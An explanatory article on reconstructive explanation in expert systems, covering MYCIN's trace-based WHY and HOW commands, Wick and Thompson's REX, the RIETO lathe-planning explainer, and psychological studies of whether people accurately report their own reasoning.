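# Reconstructive explanation in expert systems: explaining an answer by a path other than the one that produced it

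## What did early expert systems show when asked to explain themselves?

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in one narrow field by applying knowledge that its builders have collected from specialists. The builders usually write this knowledge as if-then rules. The rules and facts are stored in a knowledge base, separate from the program that draws inferences from them, so that someone can correct a rule without changing the rest. The knowledge engineer builds and repairs the knowledge base. The end user is the person who wants an answer, such as a physician with a sick patient.

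From the 1970s on, researchers wanted expert systems to explain their answers as well as give them. The obvious method is to record the steps the system took and play back that record, known as a trace. In 1989, the computer scientists Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed an alternative called reconstructive explanation, in which a separate process takes the answer and builds a new argument for it. That argument may rely on facts and inferences that the system never used.

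### MYCIN and its rules

Researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN in 1972. The program advised physicians on which organism was probably causing an infection and which drugs to give for it. A consultation was a long series of typed questions and answers about one patient.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a typical rule, number 009, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If the organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8. A certainty factor measures how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the premises were definitely true, with 1 standing for certainty.

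Rules link up when the conclusion of one supplies a premise of another. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives a simple example in which a program starts with A and uses the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" to work forward to C. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal, such as the identity of the organism. It looked up the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal and checked their premises. Any unknown premise became a new goal, and MYCIN repeated the process. When a goal had no rules, MYCIN could only ask the physician, who could not see the unfinished goals that had led to the question.

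### WHY goes up, HOW goes down

The explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from inside the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the rule under consideration in LISP, the system's programming language. The group agreed at its weekly meetings that an English version would help justify the system's question to a physician, and they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY, extended it so that a user could trace the reasoning up to the topmost goal, and added HOW to trace it back down. Two decades after the project started, Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, still described these two queries as the foundation of nearly all explanation facilities.

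Scott and colleagues reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks, fourteen questions in, whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN restates this query in full, then prints the goal one level up, which is to determine the category of the organism. It then prints Rule 037, separating the premises already established from the one still open. The established premises are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that normally live in the body.

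When the physician types WHY again, the system interprets the question as "why does the category matter?" It answers by moving up another level, to the identity of the organism and to Rule 003, which uses the category to narrow down that identity.

HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction. Each line of the earlier replies has a number, and the physician types HOW 1.3 to ask where the claim about oxygen came from. MYCIN prints that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic", and that it had accepted the first. When the physician then types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and points to question 11, because the chain of reasoning has reached something the physician typed in.

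MYCIN needed only simple mechanisms to explain itself. During a consultation it built a "history tree", in which each node was a goal, with the question or rules MYCIN had tried in order to settle it. The tree also recorded whether each rule succeeded and, if it failed, why. The WHY command moved up from a node and printed the rule that joined it to its parent, while HOW moved down and printed the rules beneath. The English came from fill-in phrases attached to the roughly 60 building blocks that made up every rule, so a new rule made of the same blocks needed no new text. MYCIN could also use the tree to answer negative questions. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found the one rule that could have concluded it, Rule 033, and reported that one of the rule's premises, that the organism was round, was already known to be false.

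An explanation of this sort stays very close to the computation. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe grant that MYCIN's replies accurately describe a portion of its reasoning. But to follow all of the reasoning, a user had to call up every rule involved.

### Whom the trace served

When an expert system gives a wrong answer, the trace leads a knowledge engineer straight to the rule that misfired. Physicians wanted a different kind of explanation, though they also valued explanation highly. When the Stanford group surveyed 200 of them, high-quality explanation came out as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, judged the existing explanation facilities far better suited to maintaining a system than to using one.

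Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, lists clutter among several reasons why a system's trace can be a poor explanation. Knowledge engineers add rules and clauses to do housekeeping, save time or prevent silly questions, and all of these appear in the trace alongside the medical reasoning. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, analyzes one example, MYCIN's Rule 535. It has five premises: the patient has meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The conclusion is that two particular bacteria may be responsible. All five premises look alike on the screen, but only the fifth is the evidence that the rule is about. The first three set the context and, by their order, control which goals MYCIN pursues first. The fourth is there because the rule's author assumed that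 children are not alcoholics, so there was no point in asking.

The order of the questions misleads in a similar way. In one consultation, MYCIN asks about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, infection in hospital, epiglottitis, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. No train of thought connects these questions, though a physician would naturally look for one. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when each rule was entered. MYCIN did have a sensible higher-level plan (establish that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial), but the plan was only implicit in the order of the clauses, so the explanation facility could not access it.

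Southwick also complains that every user gets the same answer, whether a novice or the system's designer. The problem is worse when the explanation is long. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, note that it was hard to get a coherent argument out of MYCIN once many rules had chained together. A user could make WHY cover several steps at once by typing a number after it, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that people seldom did.

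### The tetracycline rule

Clancey found the most serious gap when he tried to reuse MYCIN's knowledge base to teach medical students in a program called GUIDON. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for any patient under 8 years old. A student who asks why can get only the rule itself, translated into English.

Physicians avoid the drug in young children because it binds in growing bone, a process called chelation, and permanently discolours the teeth, which is an undesirable change to the body. MYCIN contained none of these steps. They are the same for every child, so the program could choose a drug by going straight from the age to the prohibition. Clancey resists the idea that the experts had stated the full argument and the rule writers had shortened it. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or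 answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

Clancey argues that omitting the reason for a rule can do harm even when the rule is correct, because the reason shows when to break it. Suppose a child has an infection that may be fatal. A physician who understands that the rule against giving children tetracycline protects their teeth may decide to prescribe it anyway, because the drug will not kill the child. Someone who knows only the rule has no grounds for making the exception.

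Supplying the reason has no natural stopping point. One could ask how chelation works and end up in the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks an explanation is satisfying once it reaches something the listener already understands, such as why black teeth are undesirable. The right depth therefore depends on the listener, and MYCIN's trace contains no information about the listener.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds and illustrated them with another rule. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids, the rule points to *E. coli* and two other organisms.

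- **Support** is the reason the rule holds: steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can invade.
- **Structure** is the set of groupings that the rule belongs to. Steroids are one of several things that make a patient a "compromised host", and the three organisms are all gram-negative rods, an unusual cause of meningitis.
- **Strategy** is the plan that brings the rule into play at a given moment, here the advice to consider factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses.

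### Three ways to explain a clogged fuel filter

Southwick turned Clancey's analysis into a classification of explanations, illustrated with a system that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter in a broken-down car. A *reasoning trace* explanation cites the input and the rule: the driver reported that the engine spluttered, and spluttering suggests a faulty filter. A *strategic* explanation describes the plan: the system had three engine subsystems to check and began with the fuel system because the symptoms suggested a fault there. A *deep* explanation uses a causal model of the car: a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, and without petrol the engine fails.

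A trace explanation needs only what is already in the knowledge base. Explaining a program's strategy, or the reasons behind its steps, requires further knowledge that someone has to add. Clancey's NEOMYCIN included this knowledge for strategy, and Swartout's XPLAIN included it for the reasons.

Most drivers would probably prefer the deep explanation, because it is true and makes clear what to fix. But a system whose only relevant knowledge is a rule for diagnosing filter problems from spluttering reached its conclusion without any model of petrol flow. If another component adds petrol flow to the explanation afterwards, the driver learns how engines fail but not how the program reached its diagnosis.

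### Words for the gap

Paris, Wick and Thompson named the two sides of this gap in a 1988 workshop paper, *The line of reasoning versus the line of explanation*. The line of reasoning is the sequence of inferences by which the system reached its answer. The line of explanation is the sequence the listener sees. In MYCIN, the line of explanation is just a part of the line of reasoning. Wick uses the word "coupling" for how closely the two are tied, and he observes that the tight coupling of traditional systems forced knowledge engineers to weigh every design decision for its effect on the explanations as well as on the reasoning.

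When an explanation can differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, its faithfulness and its plausibility can vary separately. Faithfulness, which writers on expert systems usually call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reports what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the listener finds it. MYCIN's replies to HOW are faithful, but a student may find them barely plausible. Clancey describes a plausible but inaccurate explanation, though of a disease rather than a program. Teachers have long told medical students to think of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the story, but the sign is still useful and the story still helps students remember it.

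A justification is an argument that an answer is right, whether or not that argument produced it. The tetracycline rule is justified because the drug discolours teeth, although the system never used that reason in a consultation. A faithful trace may also fail to justify an answer, because the inference it shows is bad. Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, and stressed making clear what the listener had not understood.

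Whether that looseness does harm depends on the explanation's purpose. Wallis and Shortliffe want explanations to do four jobs: expose errors while the system is being built, assure users that its reasoning is logical, persuade them to accept unexpected advice, and teach them. An unfaithful explanation is useless for the first job because it sends the knowledge engineer to the wrong rule. But a plausible explanation may be enough to persuade users, even when the advice is bad. Southwick warned that some explanations leave a user happy with a conclusion without conveying what the user would need to refute it. He proposed measuring an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or reject it.

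## How does Wick and Thompson's REX explain without replaying the inference?

Wick had also tried to get more information from the trace itself. With J. R. Slagle he built Joe, an explainer modelled on the opening paragraph of a news story, which covers who, what, where, when, why and how. As Southwick describes it, Joe recorded who had entered each piece of data and time-stamped every value, so that a user could ask about both. This record was fuller than MYCIN's, but it still lacked the medical reasons behind the rules. If a system like Joe had advised against tetracycline for a child, it could have reported who entered the child's age and when, but could not have explained the drug's effect on teeth.

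Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, proposed treating explanation as a complex problem in its own right. They held that an effective explanation often has to reorganize the line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. A program can't do either by printing a record of its inference. It has to work out which facts would help and how to order them into an argument, which requires knowledge of the field as well as the line of reasoning.

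A National Science Foundation grant to the University of Minnesota funded work on the same plan from July 1988 to the end of 1991. The proposed explainer would be "loosely coupled to the expert system" and would actively search for support for the system's conclusion. The grant's abstract describes presenting rule traces as a passive task and says that existing explainers used outside information, if they used any, only to justify rules already in the trace.

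Southwick's logical notation makes it easier to see what is wrong with adding information only in that way. Suppose a system has the fact P and two rules, P → R and R → S, and concludes S. The trace is "P, so R, so S". A deep explanation adds detail beneath one of the steps, such as that P → R holds because P → P′ and P′ → R. The listener learns more, but the argument still goes through R. A reconstructive explainer can go from P to S without R, for example by P → T → S, if its own knowledge contains those links. It can also start from a fact that the solver had but did not use.

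### A damp wall

This example is invented, and REX never ran on it. Suppose an expert system diagnoses damp in houses, and a householder fills in a form about a ground-floor room. An outside wall is damp from the floor up to about 80 centimetres. No pipes run inside the wall, the patch does not grow after rain, and the house dates from 1890. In the form's box for salt marks, the householder reports a white band along the top edge of the patch.

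The system applies four rules and concludes that the damp-proof course, a waterproof layer near the bottom of the wall, has failed. A householder who asks for the reasons gets the trace:

> Rule 12: The wall is damp at its foot, so the cause may be a leaking pipe, rain or a failed damp-proof course. Rule 31: There are no pipes in the wall, so the cause is not a leaking pipe. Rule 18: The patch does not grow after rain, so the cause is not rain. Rule 40: Only the damp-proof course is left and the house was built before 1900, so the damp-proof course has failed (0.8).

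A knowledge engineer could check every step of this trace, but the householder learns very little about damp from it. It doesn't connect a waterproof layer with a wet patch, and it mentions the age of the house without explanation. It omits the salt because no rule uses it.

### From cues to English

REX is the prototype Wick and Thompson described in their 1992 article. According to Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, it leaves the expert system unchanged and starts work once the system has reached its conclusion. The table follows Lacave and Díez's account of how REX gets from that conclusion to the finished text, and shows what each part would do with the damp wall.

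| Part | Takes in | Gives out | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | The facts of the case | An answer, and cues about how it got there | "Failed damp-proof course", with cues such as "considered rain" and "ruled out rain" |
| Filter | All the cues | The cues that the explanation must account for | Only the position of the damp and the conclusion |
| Explainer | The remaining cues, and its own knowledge of the field | A path from the data to the conclusion | A chain of causes linking soil, water, bricks and salt |
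| Translator | The path | English text | The explanation that the householder reads |

The explainer does most of the work, using a description of the field and rules about it, mainly about causes. Barzilay and colleagues stress that REX keeps this knowledge completely separate from the expert system's. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes REX as mapping the expert system's run onto "a textbook representation of the domain". The comparison is apt because a textbook on damp would explain how water behaves in a wall, without listing the shortcuts an experienced surveyor uses to get through a visit quickly.

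Wick describes the explainer's task as reconstructing "plausible connections" between the elements it can observe in the line of reasoning. There may be several ways to connect them or none, so the explainer has to search.

For the damp wall, suppose that the explainer's textbook knowledge includes four causal links. Soil water enters brick wherever no waterproof layer stops it. Brick draws water upwards through its pores. Water from the soil carries dissolved salts. When the water evaporates, the salts stay behind. The explainer can chain these together so that a failed damp-proof course leads both to damp at the foot of the wall and to salt at the top of the patch. The translator then produces something like this:

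> The damp-proof course has failed. Water from the soil is soaking up through the bricks, so the wall is wet from the floor upwards. The water carries salts out of the ground and leaves them behind where it dries, forming the white band at the top of the patch.

The two texts share a conclusion but only one piece of evidence, the position of the damp. The reconstruction uses the salt, which the solver did not use. It leaves out the pipes, the rain and the age of the house, which the solver needed.

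The reconstruction helps the householder by explaining what is on the wall and suggesting what sort of repair would work. But the system reached its diagnosis by elimination, which depended on there being no pipe in the wall. If the householder was wrong about that, Rule 31 should never have fired. Nobody reading the reconstruction would think to check for a pipe, which is one reason some people see this kind of explanation as deceptive.

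Lacave and Díez classify REX's explanations as macro-level, meaning they cover a whole line of argument from the evidence to the conclusion. A micro-level explanation deals with one rule or variable at a time, as MYCIN's replies did.

### Loose and tight coupling

REX can stay closer to the trace than it does in the damp case. Kühn and Birk (1993) point out in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* that it can serve different audiences by varying how tightly the explanation is coupled to the trace. The filter is the natural place to set this, because the explainer has to account for every cue that gets through, and each extra cue leaves it less freedom.

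At the loosest setting, the filter passes only the data and the conclusion, and the explainer may connect them however it can. That setting produced the text about soil and salt. If the filter also passes the cue that the system ruled out rain, the explainer must include rain in its argument. It might add that rainwater would make the patch grow after a storm, and that the patch stays the same size because the soil supplies the water.

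At the tightest setting, every cue reaches the explainer, including the list of three suspects, both eliminations and the use of the building's age. The explainer then has to follow the elimination step by step and can do little more than add reasons. It might add that builders before 1900 often used materials that crack with time. The result looks much like the trace with a commentary. It would suit someone who wanted to check the system's work, and it would include the missing pipe again.

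Even then, the explanation might not be faithful. The cues fix some points along the route, but the explainer supplies the connections between them. If whoever wrote Rule 40 included the age of the house only because most of the confirmed cases on file came from old houses, the remark about cracked materials would be a sensible justification for the rule but would have played no part in how the rule came to be there. Tight coupling limits how far an explanation can stray from the reasoning, but only the trace contains the reasoning and nothing else.

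The coupling setting is also a fairly coarse way to suit a listener. Lacave and Díez classify REX as non-adaptive, meaning that it does not update its model of the user during a session. For example, it could not detect that the householder in the invented case was a retired bricklayer.

### What does the explanation describe?

In 1992 Wick and Thompson defined explanation as an operation that takes the working of an information-processing system as input and gives a description of that working as output. Kühn and Birk quote this definition and object that it describes trace-based explanation well but gives a misleading picture of reconstruction.

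In Wick and Thompson's diagram, the explainer takes in the problem, the knowledge base, the solution and a question about part of the solution. The trace is an optional input, drawn with a dashed line. On this view, an explanation accounts for the answer and may leave out how the program reached it.

The damp wall example supports their objection, at least when the coupling is loose, because the householder's explanation describes water moving through bricks and not anything a program did. Wick's 1994 report distinguishes a *decision explanation*, which sets out the steps behind a piece of problem solving, from a *world explanation*, which accounts for things or events in the world, such as how the heart works. MYCIN's HOW command gives decision explanations. REX can answer a question about a decision with a world explanation, and a listener who does not notice the switch may mistake the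 answer for an account of the decision.

Wick and Thompson's definition is easier to defend when the coupling is tight. The cues come from the system's operation, so an explanation that has to accommodate all of them partly describes that operation.

### Choosing among possible arguments

An explainer that can choose its own path needs a way to tell good paths from bad ones. Kühn and Birk describe in detail how RIETO, a tool they built at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, does this. RIETO follows Wick and Thompson's approach but never consults a trace, so its explanations are completely decoupled from the inference.

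RIETO explains production plans for lathes, machines that spin a piece of metal against a cutting tool. A plan lists the cuts in order and gives the tool and settings for each one. In one example, seven cuts make a metal cylinder into a drive shaft, and one of the tools cuts at 450 metres per minute. The knowledge base draws on textbooks, previously solved cases and human experts. While building it, the researchers asked an expert to explain plans from a filing cabinet using statements from a textbook, so the knowledge base contained material for explaining plans as well as making them.

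Kühn and Birk borrow their standard for a logically correct explanation from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Let E be the statement that needs explaining, for example that a certain cut uses a certain speed. An explanation X combines a set T of general statements with a set A of particular facts, and together these must allow someone to deduce E:

X = T ∪ A, and X ⇒ E

X must also contain only what the deduction needs, and it must not contain E, since otherwise "the speed is 450 because the speed is 450" would count as an explanation. RIETO limits T to a single rule, so A contains one fact for each condition of that rule.

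Many rules may meet this standard, so RIETO narrows them down with four tests:

1. **Pertinence.** The rule's conclusion must concern the setting that the user asked about. At this stage RIETO also keeps rules that recommend a different value from the one in the plan.
2. **Adequacy.** The rule must apply to the problem. RIETO checks this by trying to prove each of the rule's conditions from the description of the job.
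3. **Consistency.** The rule's whole conclusion must agree with the plan. If a rule recommends a limit on speed and a limit on feed (how far the tool advances with each turn), the plan must respect both limits, even when the user asked only about speed.
4. **Specificity.** Among the rules that remain, RIETO prefers the one closest to the case. For a planned speed of 450, a rule recommending 400 to 500 would beat a rule recommending 300 to 600.

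The consistency test deliberately favours the plan by selecting the rules that support what the plan already contains, a bias Kühn and Birk openly accept. But RIETO collects the rules that disagree with the plan before it applies the test, so it can detect when the plan has no support. It then tells the user that it cannot justify the value and lists the applicable rules that recommend something else.

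In a sample session, a user asks why one tool has an insert (a replaceable cutting tip) of size 15. RIETO answers with a rule that recommends a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section. The user then asks why the rule holds, and afterwards where it came from. RIETO gives the title of a basic textbook on lathe work as the source. It answers both follow-up questions from links that the knowledge engineers recorded while building the knowledge base, so it cannot give a reason for a rule if nobody recorded one.

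REX answers only "why?" questions, according to Kühn and Birk. RIETO also answers "why not?". When a user proposes another value, RIETO sorts all the rules that pass the pertinence and adequacy tests into three groups: those that agree with the plan, those that agree with the user's value and those that agree with both. If both sides have some support, RIETO shows the user all three groups. If every argument supports the user's value, RIETO tells the user that this value is better.

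Participants in a 1993 workshop on explanation, the basis of Wick's 1994 report, thought that a trace-based explainer needs to know the solver's method mainly for comparative questions, such as "what if?" and "why not?". They thought reconstruction could remove even that need for some kinds of user, though it raised difficult issues too. RIETO shows how reconstruction can remove the need for someone who wants to know which of two cutting speeds is better. A knowledge engineer who wants to know why the program failed to pick the better speed would still need the trace.

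Building a new argument means that someone has to write knowledge for the explainer as well as the solver, unless the two share a knowledge base, as in RIETO. Barzilay and colleagues also object that REX's search for causal chains repeats much of the work the expert system has already done. Wick and Thompson (1989) argue that their model brings "significant improvements over traditional approaches". Wick wrote in 1994 that the 1992 article had demonstrated improved explanations, but he gave no measure of the improvement. The damp wall example makes it believable that explanations improve for a householder, but not for the knowledge engineer who has to repair Rule 31.

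### Explanation as a primary task

By 1994 Wick wanted reconstruction to do more than produce readable text. Traditional expert systems solve a problem first, then use a separate facility to communicate the solution. Wick argued that explanation should be a *primary task*, on the same level as problem solving and closely integrated with it.

Wick recalls that the idea provoked heated discussions at workshops in 1988 and 1990, but that most participants supported it in 1993. He was describing how his own research programme was received, so his account of this change may be generous. He also admitted that serious questions remained open.

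The workshop had set out to study how explanations depend on the kind of problem, the system's model of the object it reasons about, and the system's method. For example, a diagnosis calls for different explanations than a design does. The participants concluded that this scheme had left out the user and the context, both of which interact with all the other factors.

Wick's most modest proposal is to let the explainer substitute a more understandable method when the expert system's own is too complicated for a particular listener. This goes further than adding a few textbook facts. If the damp system had weighed forty symptoms in a numerical formula and never eliminated anything, the explainer could still present the diagnosis to the householder as a process of elimination, which is easy to follow and leads to the same answer. Knowledge engineers would also be freer to choose whichever method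 worked best. Wick added that human experts also seem to reconstruct explanations from partial memories, and that this may be part of why their explanations are so good.

The substitution is safe only when the two methods agree. They agree on this case because the explainer starts from the answer it has to reach. But they may disagree on other cases, so a householder who learned the elimination method from the explanation and applied it to a neighbour's wall could get a different result from the program's.

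Wick also wanted the solver to use explanations while it was still working on a problem. An expert system with several hypotheses could use a reconstructive explainer to work out how each might have been generated. If several problem-solving methods supported the same hypothesis, the system could raise its confidence in it significantly without changing its overall strategy. For the damp wall, the eliminations and the salt point to the same cause, and together they support it more strongly than either would alone.

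How much confidence the agreement deserves depends on where the knowledge came from. The salt is new evidence, so it adds support. If the explainer had only found another argument from the same facts, using rules the same expert wrote, a mistake by that expert could easily affect both arguments. RIETO has this risk because its explainer and problem solver share one knowledge base.

Wick was most excited by the possibility that a system could detect an error in its answer while explaining it. He compares this to someone describing a problem at work to a friend and realizing halfway through that they had missed something. A trace-based explainer can hardly do this, because it presents only what was already in the solver's reasoning. A reconstructive explainer can bring in facts and hypotheses that the solver never considered. If one of them conflicts with the solution, the solver could change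 its strategy and try again.

Wick thought this would be especially useful when a system's strategy might be unsound, such as when it had learned some of its rules from experience. An explainer trying to justify such a rule might find exceptions that the learning program had missed. For example, people wrote MYCIN's tetracycline rule, but if a program had learned it from thousands of past prescriptions, an explainer with some textbook knowledge could supply the missing reason and flag the exception Clancey described, a child whose infection may be fatal.

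Wick raised this as a future possibility and did not report that REX had corrected a solver in this way. The possibility is also in some tension with the basic design, because the Minnesota proposal was for an explainer that searches for support for the system's conclusion, and such a program will tend to find support wherever there is any. If the wall is damp because of a leaking pipe that nobody knows about, the explainer might still put together its chain of soil, water and salt, and give the householder a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis.

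To catch errors, an explainer has to report when its search finds no support for the plan. RIETO separates two such cases. When no rule applies to the user's question, it reports that it cannot give an explanation. This may mean only that the knowledge base has a gap, and the plan could still be good. When the only rules that apply recommend a different value, RIETO lists them, which gives the user a real reason to doubt the plan.

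## Do human experts also reconstruct their reasons?

Wick based part of his case for reconstruction on his observation that human experts do it too. According to him, when experts explain how they solved a problem, they fill gaps in their memory with related knowledge, such as the contents of a textbook.

The argument is that human experts reconstruct their reasons, so expert systems should too. Psychologists have found a good deal of support for the first claim, but the second doesn't follow so easily. People reconstruct because they no longer remember what they did, whereas a program can store a complete trace. Much of the research that shows people reconstructing their reasons also shows them getting those reasons wrong.

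### Explaining an integral

Suppose a mathematics teacher needs the integral of x·eˣ, a function whose rate of change is x·eˣ. She guesses x·eˣ and differentiates it to check. The result is x·eˣ + eˣ, which is too big by eˣ. Since eˣ is its own derivative, she subtracts it from her guess and gets the answer, x·eˣ − eˣ, plus any constant.

A student asks the teacher how she found the answer. The teacher writes down the rule for integration by parts, ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du, and sets u = x and dv = eˣ dx. The rule gives x·eˣ − ∫eˣ dx, which is x·eˣ − eˣ. The argument is valid, and the student can use the method on other integrals, but the teacher found the answer by guessing and then correcting the guess.

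*Reconstructive explanation: A case study in integral calculus* used verbal protocols, which are records of what people say about their thinking, and found that explanation was decoupled from problem solving. This fits Wick's description of experts. In calculus, a student loses little by hearing a different route from the one that produced the answer, because anyone can check an integral by differentiating it.

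Now suppose the teacher adds the extra eˣ when she should subtract it, and writes x·eˣ + eˣ. Working through integration by parts for the student might well expose the error, and Wick hoped a system could catch its own mistakes this way. But it would not show that she went wrong while repairing a guess. A colleague who wanted to know why she keeps making this mistake would need to hear what she actually did.

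### Thinking aloud and looking back

For the claim about memory, Wick cited a 1984 book by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who had already set out their theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). In their theory, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once, and people can report these directly. Some of these items pass into long-term memory. To report them later, a person has to retrieve them, and may miss something or retrieve the wrong thing.

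The timing of a report therefore matters a lot. In a concurrent report, people think aloud, saying whatever they are attending to as they work. In a retrospective report, they describe their thinking afterwards. Much of the material may still be in short-term memory if the task was short and the question comes immediately, but most of it is gone after a long series of problems.

Practice makes some steps impossible to report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 will usually think of 315, the product of 7 and 45, along the way and can report it. Someone adding 3 and 4 just gets 7. As people become skilled, more of their work becomes like adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program. The process typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results are no longer available to report. A novice can therefore sometimes describe steps that an expert cannot.

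This is awkward for anyone building an expert system by interviewing specialists. It also fits the trouble Clancey's physicians had justifying their own rules. Some may once have known the reasons and stopped needing them, while others may have learned only the rules.

When people can't remember how they did something, they infer it. A question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites them to draw on general knowledge of how one ought to do such tasks, and Ericsson and Simon warn that the resulting report may have little to do with what happened. Wick admired a very similar process. He thought textbook knowledge improved an expert's explanation, while the psychologists he relied on thought it could make a report inaccurate. Both views can be right, since Wick cared about how useful the explanation was to a listener and the psychologists wanted evidence about thinking.

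In one experiment with a wheel of fortune, patterns signalled whether a boy would win, and he learned to predict the wins correctly. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he accurately said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the actual signals.

Ericsson and Simon cite evidence that people can sometimes report their own thinking accurately. In one card-sorting study, participants stated the rule they were following on each trial, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another study, participants looked back at how they had solved four short problems, and their accounts matched more than 90 per cent of their runs of responses. These tasks are simple, with rules that people can hold in mind, so the results are weaker evidence about a physician weighing a dozen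 symptoms. But they show that people can answer accurately when asked about a specific episode at the right time.

*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that thinking aloud while making a decision generally worked better than reporting afterwards, because it produced more material and revealed more of the steps leading to the choice. In other tests, though, thinking aloud changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between gambles, so the record may describe a slightly different process from the one people follow when silent.

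Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that voicing one's thoughts during a task may slow them down but won't change their course. Explaining those thoughts requires a person to attend to further information and connections, which can change how they solve the problem. If the mathematics teacher had had to justify every step as she worked, she might well have used integration by parts from the start. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* drew the distinction again in 1998, contrasting think-aloud protocols with descriptions and explanations of thinking.

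### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) took a more pessimistic view of self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people may explain their judgments and choices by working out what would plausibly cause a person to respond that way, rather than by consulting any memory of the process.

For their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson set up a supposed consumer survey in a shop. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that knit, weave and sheerness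 seem like better reasons for liking stockings than their position on a table.

The shoppers were not experts and were not solving a problem. An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, is closer to Wick's case. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Most then found this solution within about 45 seconds.

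When participants were asked how they got the idea, some said it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor described thinking of swinging across a river, and of monkeys swinging from trees. The monkeys may have crossed the professor's mind, but the account left out the moving cord. Even after persistent questioning, only slightly under a third of the participants mentioned Maier's hint. Maier also gave some participants a useless hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

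If people are working out plausible causes, an outsider should be able to do it just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants then judged her on four qualities and estimated how each of the five factors had affected each judgment. Separate observers saw only a short description of each factor, not the file, and said how they thought it would affect such a judgment.

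The table gives correlations. A value of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses | Participants' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

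Participants described the influences on their judgment of intelligence very accurately, and so did the observers, whose answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. People commonly believe that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent, and in this case it did. On the other three judgments, the common beliefs were wrong, and both groups made the same mistakes.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore counted a correct report as evidence of self-awareness only if it was more accurate than the guess of an observer who had a general description of the case. By that standard, an expert who gives the textbook reason for a diagnosis, and really did use it, has not yet shown any knowledge of how he or she reached the diagnosis, because another expert could have given the same reason from the case notes.

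### How far the criticism reaches

Ericsson and Simon thought their own theory predicted most of these failures. In many of the studies, researchers asked questions that people could answer without consulting memory, or asked too late. Some asked how people would have reacted under different conditions, which people could not answer from memory. Others asked about effects that only a comparison between groups can reveal. A person who read one version of a job application cannot remember reading the other, and can only guess what effect the change had.

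They also noticed a detail in Maier's results that Nisbett and Wilson had passed over. The people who failed to mention the hint all described the solution as arriving in a single step. This suggests that people could report the hint when it had left some trace in memory. It does little to explain why some people confidently credited the useless hint.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also conceded that a factor such as position may have been only one of several causes, so people who gave another reason may sometimes have been naming a more important one. Later critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and also objected to the statistics. A reanalysis of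 the job-application study found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. The correlations in the table are a weak basis for a general theory, since each one compares averages for only five factors.

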